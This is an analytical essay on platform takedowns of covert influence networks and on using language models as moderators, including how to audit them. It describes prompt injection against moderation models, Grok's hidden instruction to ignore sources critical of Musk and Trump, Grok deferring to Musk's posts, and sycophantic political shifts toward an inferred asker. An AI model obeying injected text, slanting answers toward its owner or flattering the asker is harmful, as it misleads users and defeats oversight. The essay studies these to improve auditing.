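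People making these claims could now cite a figure from X's announcement. Chris Stewart, a former member of the House Intelligence Committee, told Deseret News (2026), "It's not just 200; it's probably 200,000." He appears to have used the size of the whole farm as the number of accounts posting about one topic, when 0.1% of the farm was known to have done so. Senator Dave McCormick wrote that China wanted America "divided, afraid to build, and dependent". Alabama Daily News (2026) discussed the disclosure alongside the state's race for governor, where the Republican candidate, Tommy Tuberville, had already blamed Chinese propaganda and his Democratic opponent was proposing a one-year moratorium on data centers. The Daily Wire went further and reported that bots were prompting states such as Maine to ban new construction.

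The claim also changed as others repeated it. X called the debate legitimate and did not say that any posts were false. An incident database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recorded that the accounts had spread "misinformation". *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026) labels that summary as AI-generated. Some of the posts linked to genuine reporting. Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* shows that one article X identified came from the Southern Maryland Chronicle, a local news site whose publisher then had to respond to press questions.

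The opposition is far too large for 200 accounts to explain. Walker (2026) reported in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* that a University of Pennsylvania survey in early August found 61% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, up 12 points since February and March. The posts Linvill found predate that rise, and X had already suspended the accounts. Republican governor Greg Abbott, who froze construction in Texas, said he had listened to constituents and that China had nothing to do with it.

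The accusation can harm real organisers even when every removed account was fake. A takedown is not evidence against people who agree with the removed accounts. Nonprofits that O'Leary accused of taking Chinese money have sued him. Stewart himself warned developers against telling residents that China had duped them, because some of the residents' concerns were real.

### The owner's stake

X now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which also builds data centers. Musk's AI company, xAI, bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. The filing estimated that Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the sale. The AI business took the name SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. SpaceXAI makes the chatbot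 Grok and writes its instructions. SpaceX says in its latest quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), that it is evaluating a combination with Tesla, Musk's car company.

SpaceX spent $12.7 billion on its AI segment in 2025, or 61% of its capital spending. In the second quarter of 2026, the segment's revenue reached $2.56 billion and its computing capacity reached 1.4 gigawatts, up from 0.4 a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The segment signed cloud contracts worth $14.1 billion that quarter. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reports that the company expects most of its value to come from AI.

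SpaceX warned investors that the supply of affordable power and water increasingly limits its data centers, and that it relies on regulations that allow large-scale generation from natural gas. The 200 accounts were posting about electricity prices and the grid, and public anger over those subjects could lead to the restrictions that SpaceX described as a risk.

None of this shows that Musk or anyone at SpaceX asked for the announcement. X did not answer Walker's request for comment, and nobody has published internal messages like those that revealed Facebook's disputes. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, urges caution, saying that every report he has seen on Chinese propaganda about data centers came from a large technology company with a "vested interest" in building them. OpenAI's report, the best corroboration for X's, also comes from a company with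 that interest.

X has a good case for removing the accounts. They were probably fake, they broke a rule that applies regardless of topic, and a working detector should suspend such accounts after two or three posts. DiResta agrees that failed operations are worth disrupting, because fake accounts can build an audience if left alone. If X did suspend them in January, as Linvill's data indicate, it acted months before the announcement could help anyone in an argument about data centers.

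Disclosure is also better than Facebook's silence about the Indian army's network. X's post at least gave Linvill a hashtag to search for, and he could not have run his check without the screenshots.

But the early removal makes the later announcement harder to explain as routine. X chose to describe only 200 accounts out of 200,000, apparently seven months after suspending at least some of them. It may have wanted to follow up on OpenAI's report, or thought the subject newsworthy, and a company with no stake in AI might have made the same choice. X could have addressed the suspicion that its stake in AI influenced the announcement by giving outside researchers the full set of posts, as Twitter did in 2022. But the European Commission recently fined X €120 million, partly for denying researchers access to public data, as DiResta recounts in *Transparency is Censorship*.

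X's post announcing this had 3.2 million views when The Next Web reported on it, so the post showed the campaign's cartoons to far more people than the 59 accounts had reached.

### Where a preference can enter

Error rates would not reveal any of these problems. Suppose two political camps each run 50 covert networks, and a platform never removes a genuine account. Its investigators spend most of their time on one camp, so they remove 40 of its networks and 10 of the other's. The company then announces 30 of the 40 removals and one of the 10. The public sees 30 times as many removals from one camp as from the other, although both ran the same number of networks and every removal was correct.

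Different records would expose the bias at each stage.

| Stage | Example | What the preference changes | Record that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Honduras and Azerbaijan waited behind richer countries | Recall, which falls for some countries or causes | Leads received and opened by country, with waiting times |
| Removal | An Indian politician's apparent link stopped an agreed action | Who can break the rule safely | Confirmed networks left up, with the reason and who decided |
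| Announcement | X described 200 accounts out of 200,000 | What the public thinks manipulation looks like | A list of all takedowns, with topic, date of removal and reach |

A platform could keep these records without telling operators how it catches them. The records would still need interpretation, since Russia may get more attention than Honduras because it runs more operations. Waiting times are therefore more informative than totals. If two networks have similar reach and the evidence against them is equally strong, but the platform acts on one after a week and the other after eleven months, the number of operations each country runs does not explain the difference.

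## AI models as judges of speech, and how they can be checked

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, now do some of the moderation work once done by people. In May 2025, Meta said that these models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas, and that it was using them to clear posts they were highly confident broke no rules (WYSU, 2025). In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely more on AI and less on outside contractors, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models have replaced half of human review requests. Meta wants AI to handle 90% of tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026.

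According to daily.dev, Meta also reported that error rates fell by over 60% in early tests, and said that people would still oversee high-risk decisions such as appeals against disabled accounts. The drop could mean fewer wrongful removals, fewer missed violations or both, and these errors affect different people. Nobody reviews the posts that a model clears, so the violations it misses go unnoticed unless Meta rechecks a sample.

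When TikTok announced cuts to its British moderation staff in August 2025, it said that automation made more than 85% of its removals. That figure does not separate language models from older software. Since July 2025, X has let AI programs write Community Notes, the short corrections that appear under posts, though human raters still decide which notes readers see. X users also ask xAI's chatbot, Grok, whether posts are true.

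Companies have said much less about using language models to judge covert networks. In the statement that RTÉ quoted, Meta said its new systems suited areas where opponents keep changing their tactics, such as drug sales and scams. Covert networks also fit that description, but a model that reads only the posts can't tell whether one phone runs 30 accounts. If a platform gave it the CIB rule without login records, the model would have to guess from the content of the posts who was behind them, so in practice it would be enforcing a rule about content instead of behavior.

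### Rules in the prompt

Changing a trained classifier's rule means labelling new examples and training it again. With a language model, a platform can write the rule in ordinary words and send it to the model along with each post. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes this approach, which lets staff update moderation by editing the text. Outsiders can understand such a rule if they are allowed to see it, whereas nobody could tell from Botometer's 1,000 features what it counted as a bot. However, one employee can change the rule for everyone in a few seconds.

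Because the model reads the rule and the post together, operators can cheat by putting instructions to the model inside a post, for example a sentence claiming that a moderator has already approved it. This is called prompt injection. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) lists it among the reasons a written rule is not stable enough on its own.

Language models can also give a reason for each verdict. The model generates this reason as text, and it may not describe what caused the verdict.

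### Different models, different verdicts

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested how much the choice of model matters. They used templates to generate about 1.3 million English sentences, most of which joined a hateful phrase to one of 125 groups, and scored them with seven systems. Hateful sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.417 on OpenAI's moderation service and 0.943 on Mistral's.

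The gap overstates the disagreement because the two services use different scales. Fasching and Lelkes inferred that OpenAI's service flags sentences scoring above about 0.40 and Mistral's flags those above 0.629, so each service's average is above its own threshold. Comparing groups within one system avoids this problem. OpenAI's service gave the same phrases an average score of 0.814 when they were about Christians, almost twice the score for "woke people". Whether this is an error depends on the platform's rules. Many hate speech rules protect religion but not political opinion, and a platform with such a rule might want this result.

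Mistral's service also gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03. Mistral's seems to react to the group and OpenAI's to the sentiment. A platform that switched from one to the other would therefore change its rule in practice, even if its published policy stayed the same.

According to *Case as Judge* (2026), small changes in how a policy is written or presented can also change the decision on the same content. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that models mostly gave the same answer when asked three times, but that definitions containing exceptions generally made them less consistent. X and TikTok both make an exception for authentic campaigning in their rules on coordination. If this result carries over to those rules, models would be least consistent on the accounts of genuine organisers.

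### What a definition changes

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether a better definition produces better verdicts. They used 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs that some members of the insulted group have reclaimed as a friendly or proud term. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. They ran the posts through four general language models and four systems built for moderation, then gave the systems that accept instructions a second prompt with fuller definitions.

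Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges. It is 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The systems' kappa with the community's majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right for about 59% of the posts. Only two systems did better, both from OpenAI and both only with the fuller definitions. WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Its makers designed it to screen requests to chatbots, so this result is better evidence that it was used for the wrong job than that it was badly built.

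Agreement was lowest for the slur against Black people, where nearly every system scored below zero. Some of the disagreement may be about who was speaking, because the community members who supplied the labels had to assume that the author belonged to the group, and the models' task, as Chance and Chang describe it, did not include that assumption. A moderator reviewing an anonymous account may not know whether the author belongs to the group either.

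The fuller definitions helped some models and harmed others. When they led Llama 3 or WildChat to change a verdict, the new verdict was more often wrong than right. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, improved most. Its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language was not a violation. Chance and Chang attribute the gain to generally lower scores rather than better interpretation of the posts. However, the model's average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for hateful ones, so the statement had more effect on reclaimed uses, as intended. The statement also made the model more likely to miss real abuse.

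The definitions affected the models' explanations more clearly. Models repeated the words of the definitions whichever verdict they gave. The word "reclamatory" appeared only in the longer prompt, yet it became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the slur against Black people was derogatory. Different models also gave very similar explanations even when their labels differed. Someone who appeals a removal may receive an explanation that mostly restates the rule, and an auditor who reads only the explanations could conclude that the model is applying the rule well.

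Most of the systems in both experiments date from 2024, and newer models may read context better. Neither experiment tested covert networks, where the facts that matter are mostly not in the text.

### Political topics and political askers

*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) measured how often three older models wrongly flagged text when a political topic was added in front of it. The table shows the change in false positive rate in percentage points.

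| Model | Democratic topic | Republican topic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | +0.16 |
| GPT-3.5 | +0.38 | +1.16 |
| Llama 3.1 | +0.18 | +1.06 |

At GPT-3.5's rates, a million harmless posts would produce about 11,600 extra false alarms for the Republican topic and 3,800 for the Democratic one. The difference is well outside the margin of error for GPT-3.5, less clearly so for Llama 3.1, and within it for GPT-4. An overall accuracy figure would not show a gap of under one percentage point.

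A model's politics are hard to measure because its answers depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three political questionnaires to six leading models and varied only what the asker said about themselves, collecting 30,990 responses. All six models leaned left when the asker stated no identity. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats' answers fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six models moved right of center.

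These were opinion questions, and a model applying a moderation rule might shift less. Still, a company could get the result it wanted by choosing how to introduce the questions. An auditor should send test cases through the same channel and with the same prompt as ordinary posts, so that the model gets no sign of a test.

### Grok's instructions

In February 2025 users got Grok to display its instructions and found a line telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking, and that xAI removed it once users pointed it out. If he was right, one person could change what Grok told people about the company's owner without anyone else's approval. In May Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.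 xAI again blamed an unauthorised change, began publishing Grok's instructions and promised to prevent staff from changing them without review.

In July 2025, when people asked Grok 4 for its opinion on Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Elon Musk's posts before answering. Simon Willison, a programmer, reproduced this and found no instruction telling the model to do so. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked up what xAI or Musk thought to match the company's view. xAI added an instruction telling Grok to rely on its own analysis. The company's explanation fits what Willison saw, but outsiders cannot tell what in the model's training caused this behavior.

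In these cases, Grok was answering questions, not removing accounts. But if a platform asked such a model whether a network was manipulating a debate about data centers, or about the owner himself, the answer could favor the owner even if nobody had asked for that.

### OpenAI as an enforcer

AI companies also police influence operations among their own users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines them as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding the identity or intentions of those responsible. The definition does not require fake accounts, and the word "intentions" makes it broad, because many ordinary campaigners do not reveal all their intentions.

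OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers two sets of banned ChatGPT accounts. One belonged to Russian operators who seemed to control the Social Research Center, a supposed research platform in Latin America, through an invented woman called Mia Clark. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) reports that the center's local employees apparently did their research in good faith. The other set belonged to Iranian users who placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists.

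OpenAI had evidence that social media platforms rarely see. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, in which they discussed wages, hiring and firing, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). OpenAI concluded from this that they ran the center. Such reports can establish purpose more directly than shared logins, but their writers had reason to exaggerate. OpenAI warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with and that their claims "cannot be taken at face value", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

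Outsiders could confirm part of OpenAI's account.

| What OpenAI reported | What outsiders could confirm | What they had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Invented journalists placed almost 100 articles | At least 21 articles by four of the names in Middle East Monitor, and posts on Daily Kos | The full list, and the link between the names and the banned accounts |
| Russians ran the Social Research Center | The center presented itself in public as a research platform | The internal reports |
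| Fake audio and false claims spread in Ecuador and Bolivia | A fact-check and official denials | That these operators made them |
| A fake email led schools in Peru to hold events about Ukraine | Press reports of one event, and a Polish politician's reaction | That the email caused the event |

The first row relies on NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), which also cites NBC News. OpenAI had not named the outlets, so reporters had to find them.

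The last row matters most for the operation's rating. OpenAI rated the operation 5 on a six-point impact scale, its highest rating so far. NPR links this rating to a political figure's public response. The operators claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority and told schools to hold events that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported such an event, a Polish outlet picked it up, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament proposed an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. The coverage and the proposal could both have followed from an event that a school had planned by itself. The school could settle the question by saying whether it had received the operators' email.

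OpenAI named no Russian agency, but it said the operators asked about Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. This is a reasonable lead but weak evidence of who employed them, since a rival or a contractor might ask the same questions. The August case, which concerned another supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, had a better outside check. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that researchers linked to the institute, who had no obvious reason to help OpenAI, said the affiliation was false.

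Bans can also hit genuine users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a "gray zone", where a request to translate a text or build a website could be innocent or abusive. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators asking for code to automate logins, which a marketing agency might also want. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, but this total doesn't show how many users it investigated and cleared, or banned by mistake.

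OpenAI is sometimes also a party to the dispute. Besides the campaign against data centers, it reported a second group of accounts that accused it of letting ChatGPT users' data leak, and it called the allegations "entirely false". The accounts may well have been fake, but OpenAI did not need to judge an accusation against itself to ban them.

### How many accounts an audit needs

Suppose an auditor runs an AI judge on 300 genuine accounts, chosen at random, and it flags none of them. If the judge's false positive rate is F, the chance of this result is

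(1 − F)³⁰⁰

which is about 5% when F is 1%, so 1% is the upper limit, calculated as for Meta's takedowns. As a rule of thumb, n accounts without an error put the upper limit at about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 accounts.

| Genuine accounts checked | Wrongly flagged | Upper limit on the false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% |

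Even 0.1% may be too high. On a platform with 100 million genuine accounts, it would mean 100,000 people wrongly flagged.

If the platform also discloses the total number of flags, a sample of flagged accounts is more efficient. With q as the share of all accounts that the judge flags, P as its precision and π as the base rate,

F = q(1 − P) / (1 − π)

The detector in this example flagged 10,890 accounts in a population of one million that included 1,000 covert accounts. If an auditor checked 300 of the flagged accounts and found 275 genuine, P would be about 8%, and F would be about 1.0%, plus or minus about 0.03 percentage points. The auditor would learn far more from these 300 accounts than from 300 drawn from the whole population, because every flagged account is a possible error, while most genuine accounts in a general sample were never close to being flagged.

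Neither sample measures how many operators go undetected. That detector missed 100 operators among 989,110 unflagged accounts, so a random sample of 3,000 of those accounts would contain about 0.3 operators on average. Planted accounts, like the ones the NATO centre in Riga buys, give a better estimate of recall, though they are usually cruder than the operators a platform most wants to find.

### Who labels the sample

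These calculations assume that somebody can tell which accounts are genuine. To check this, the auditor can mix flagged and unflagged accounts, hide the judge's verdicts and give each case to reviewers who disagree politically. If reviewers from the left and the right both consider a flagged account genuine, the flag is an error by either side's standards. The auditor should separately report cases where reviewers split along political lines, because these are disputes about the rule that a larger sample won't resolve. X's Community Notes similarly shows a note only when raters who usually disagree both find it helpful.

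Blind review could have shown early on that the Hamilton 68 list included many genuine users. Its drawback is mostly the time it takes. If three reviewers each spend ten minutes on every one of 3,000 accounts, they work 1,500 hours in total. They also need to see login records, because careful fakes look genuine from their posts, and each extra person who sees those records increases the risk to users' privacy.

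An overall error rate can hide errors that fall on one political side, as it would have in the Telegram experiment, so the auditor needs a rate for each group. Checking that the rate is no higher than 0.1% in each of ten groups would mean reviewing 30,000 accounts, which would take 15,000 hours. The auditor would also have to record people's political leanings, which EU law treats as sensitive data, and a government could misuse those records.

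Comparing suspects with control accounts shows whether the suspects did anything unusual. This would have exposed the weakness in Wang and colleagues' claim of cooperation between states. An auditor of an AI judge could add known open campaigns, such as a union drive or a fan club's hashtag, and count how often the model calls them manipulation. Controls take comparatively little effort, but someone has to confirm that they are genuine.

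### Recording the rule and the model

If a platform publishes its rules with a dated log of changes, outsiders can see what changed and when. Meta's log for inauthentic behavior, for example, shows that Meta dropped the condition about public debate. For an AI judge, the log would have to include the prompt. A public prompt log could have exposed Grok's February 2025 instruction on the day someone added it. But publishing the prompt also helps operators, who can test posts against it until one passes, so a platform might show the full text only to an auditor and publish a summary of each change.

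No instruction caused Grok to search for Musk's views in July, so a prompt log would not have revealed the searches. To catch such changes, the platform would have to rerun a fixed set of cases whenever it updated the prompt or the model, and publish how many verdicts changed. Rerunning Botometer on a fixed set of accounts would have shown whether the tool or the German parties' followers had changed between 2017 and 2019. Such a set has to stay secret and be replaced regularly, because developers may train on it, as Botometer's developers did with the politicians' accounts.

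The method in *Case as Judge* would make such a record part of the system. The platform stores labelled past cases and decides each new post by a vote among similar cases, without a language model making the final decision. Changing the policy means relabelling cases, which leaves a record of changes that an auditor can inspect one by one. The verdicts then depend on who chose and labelled the cases.

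### Access for outsiders

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is the main legal route for outside researchers to get platform data. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask companies directly for public data. For internal data, they apply to the regulator in the country where the company is based, which for Meta, TikTok and X is Ireland. They have to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and study risks to the EU. The company can ask the regulator to amend a request if it does not have the data, or if access would endanger security or trade secrets. The rules for internal data took effect in October 2025.

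A researcher could use Article 40 to request a random sample of an AI judge's verdicts, the prompt version used for each, and a summary of the login evidence. In Romania, TikTok's internal records could have helped test the intelligence summaries, but applications take months, and the court ruled long before one could have succeeded. Article 40 would also be little help with the Indian army's network in Kashmir or X's claims about American data centers, because neither mainly concerned a risk to the EU.

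Outside access matters less if the people who run the judge have no stake in its verdicts. At Facebook, executives responsible for relations with the Indian government could delay the removal of that government's network. A platform could let such executives advise on staff safety while an investigator who does not report to them makes the decision and records the reason. With an AI judge, someone other than the person who edits the prompt should approve the edit, as xAI promised after May 2025. For takedowns that involve the owner's business, such as the one in X's announcement about data centers, an outside body could choose which accounts to describe.

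This kind of separation slows decisions and costs money. The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* calls for Meta to publish its assessments of the new AI systems and for independent oversight of how they make decisions. Meta created the board, and platforms pay for the yearly audits that EU law requires. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce that pressure by choosing the auditor and billing the platform, though this would give a government more influence over who checks the platform's judgement of political speech.
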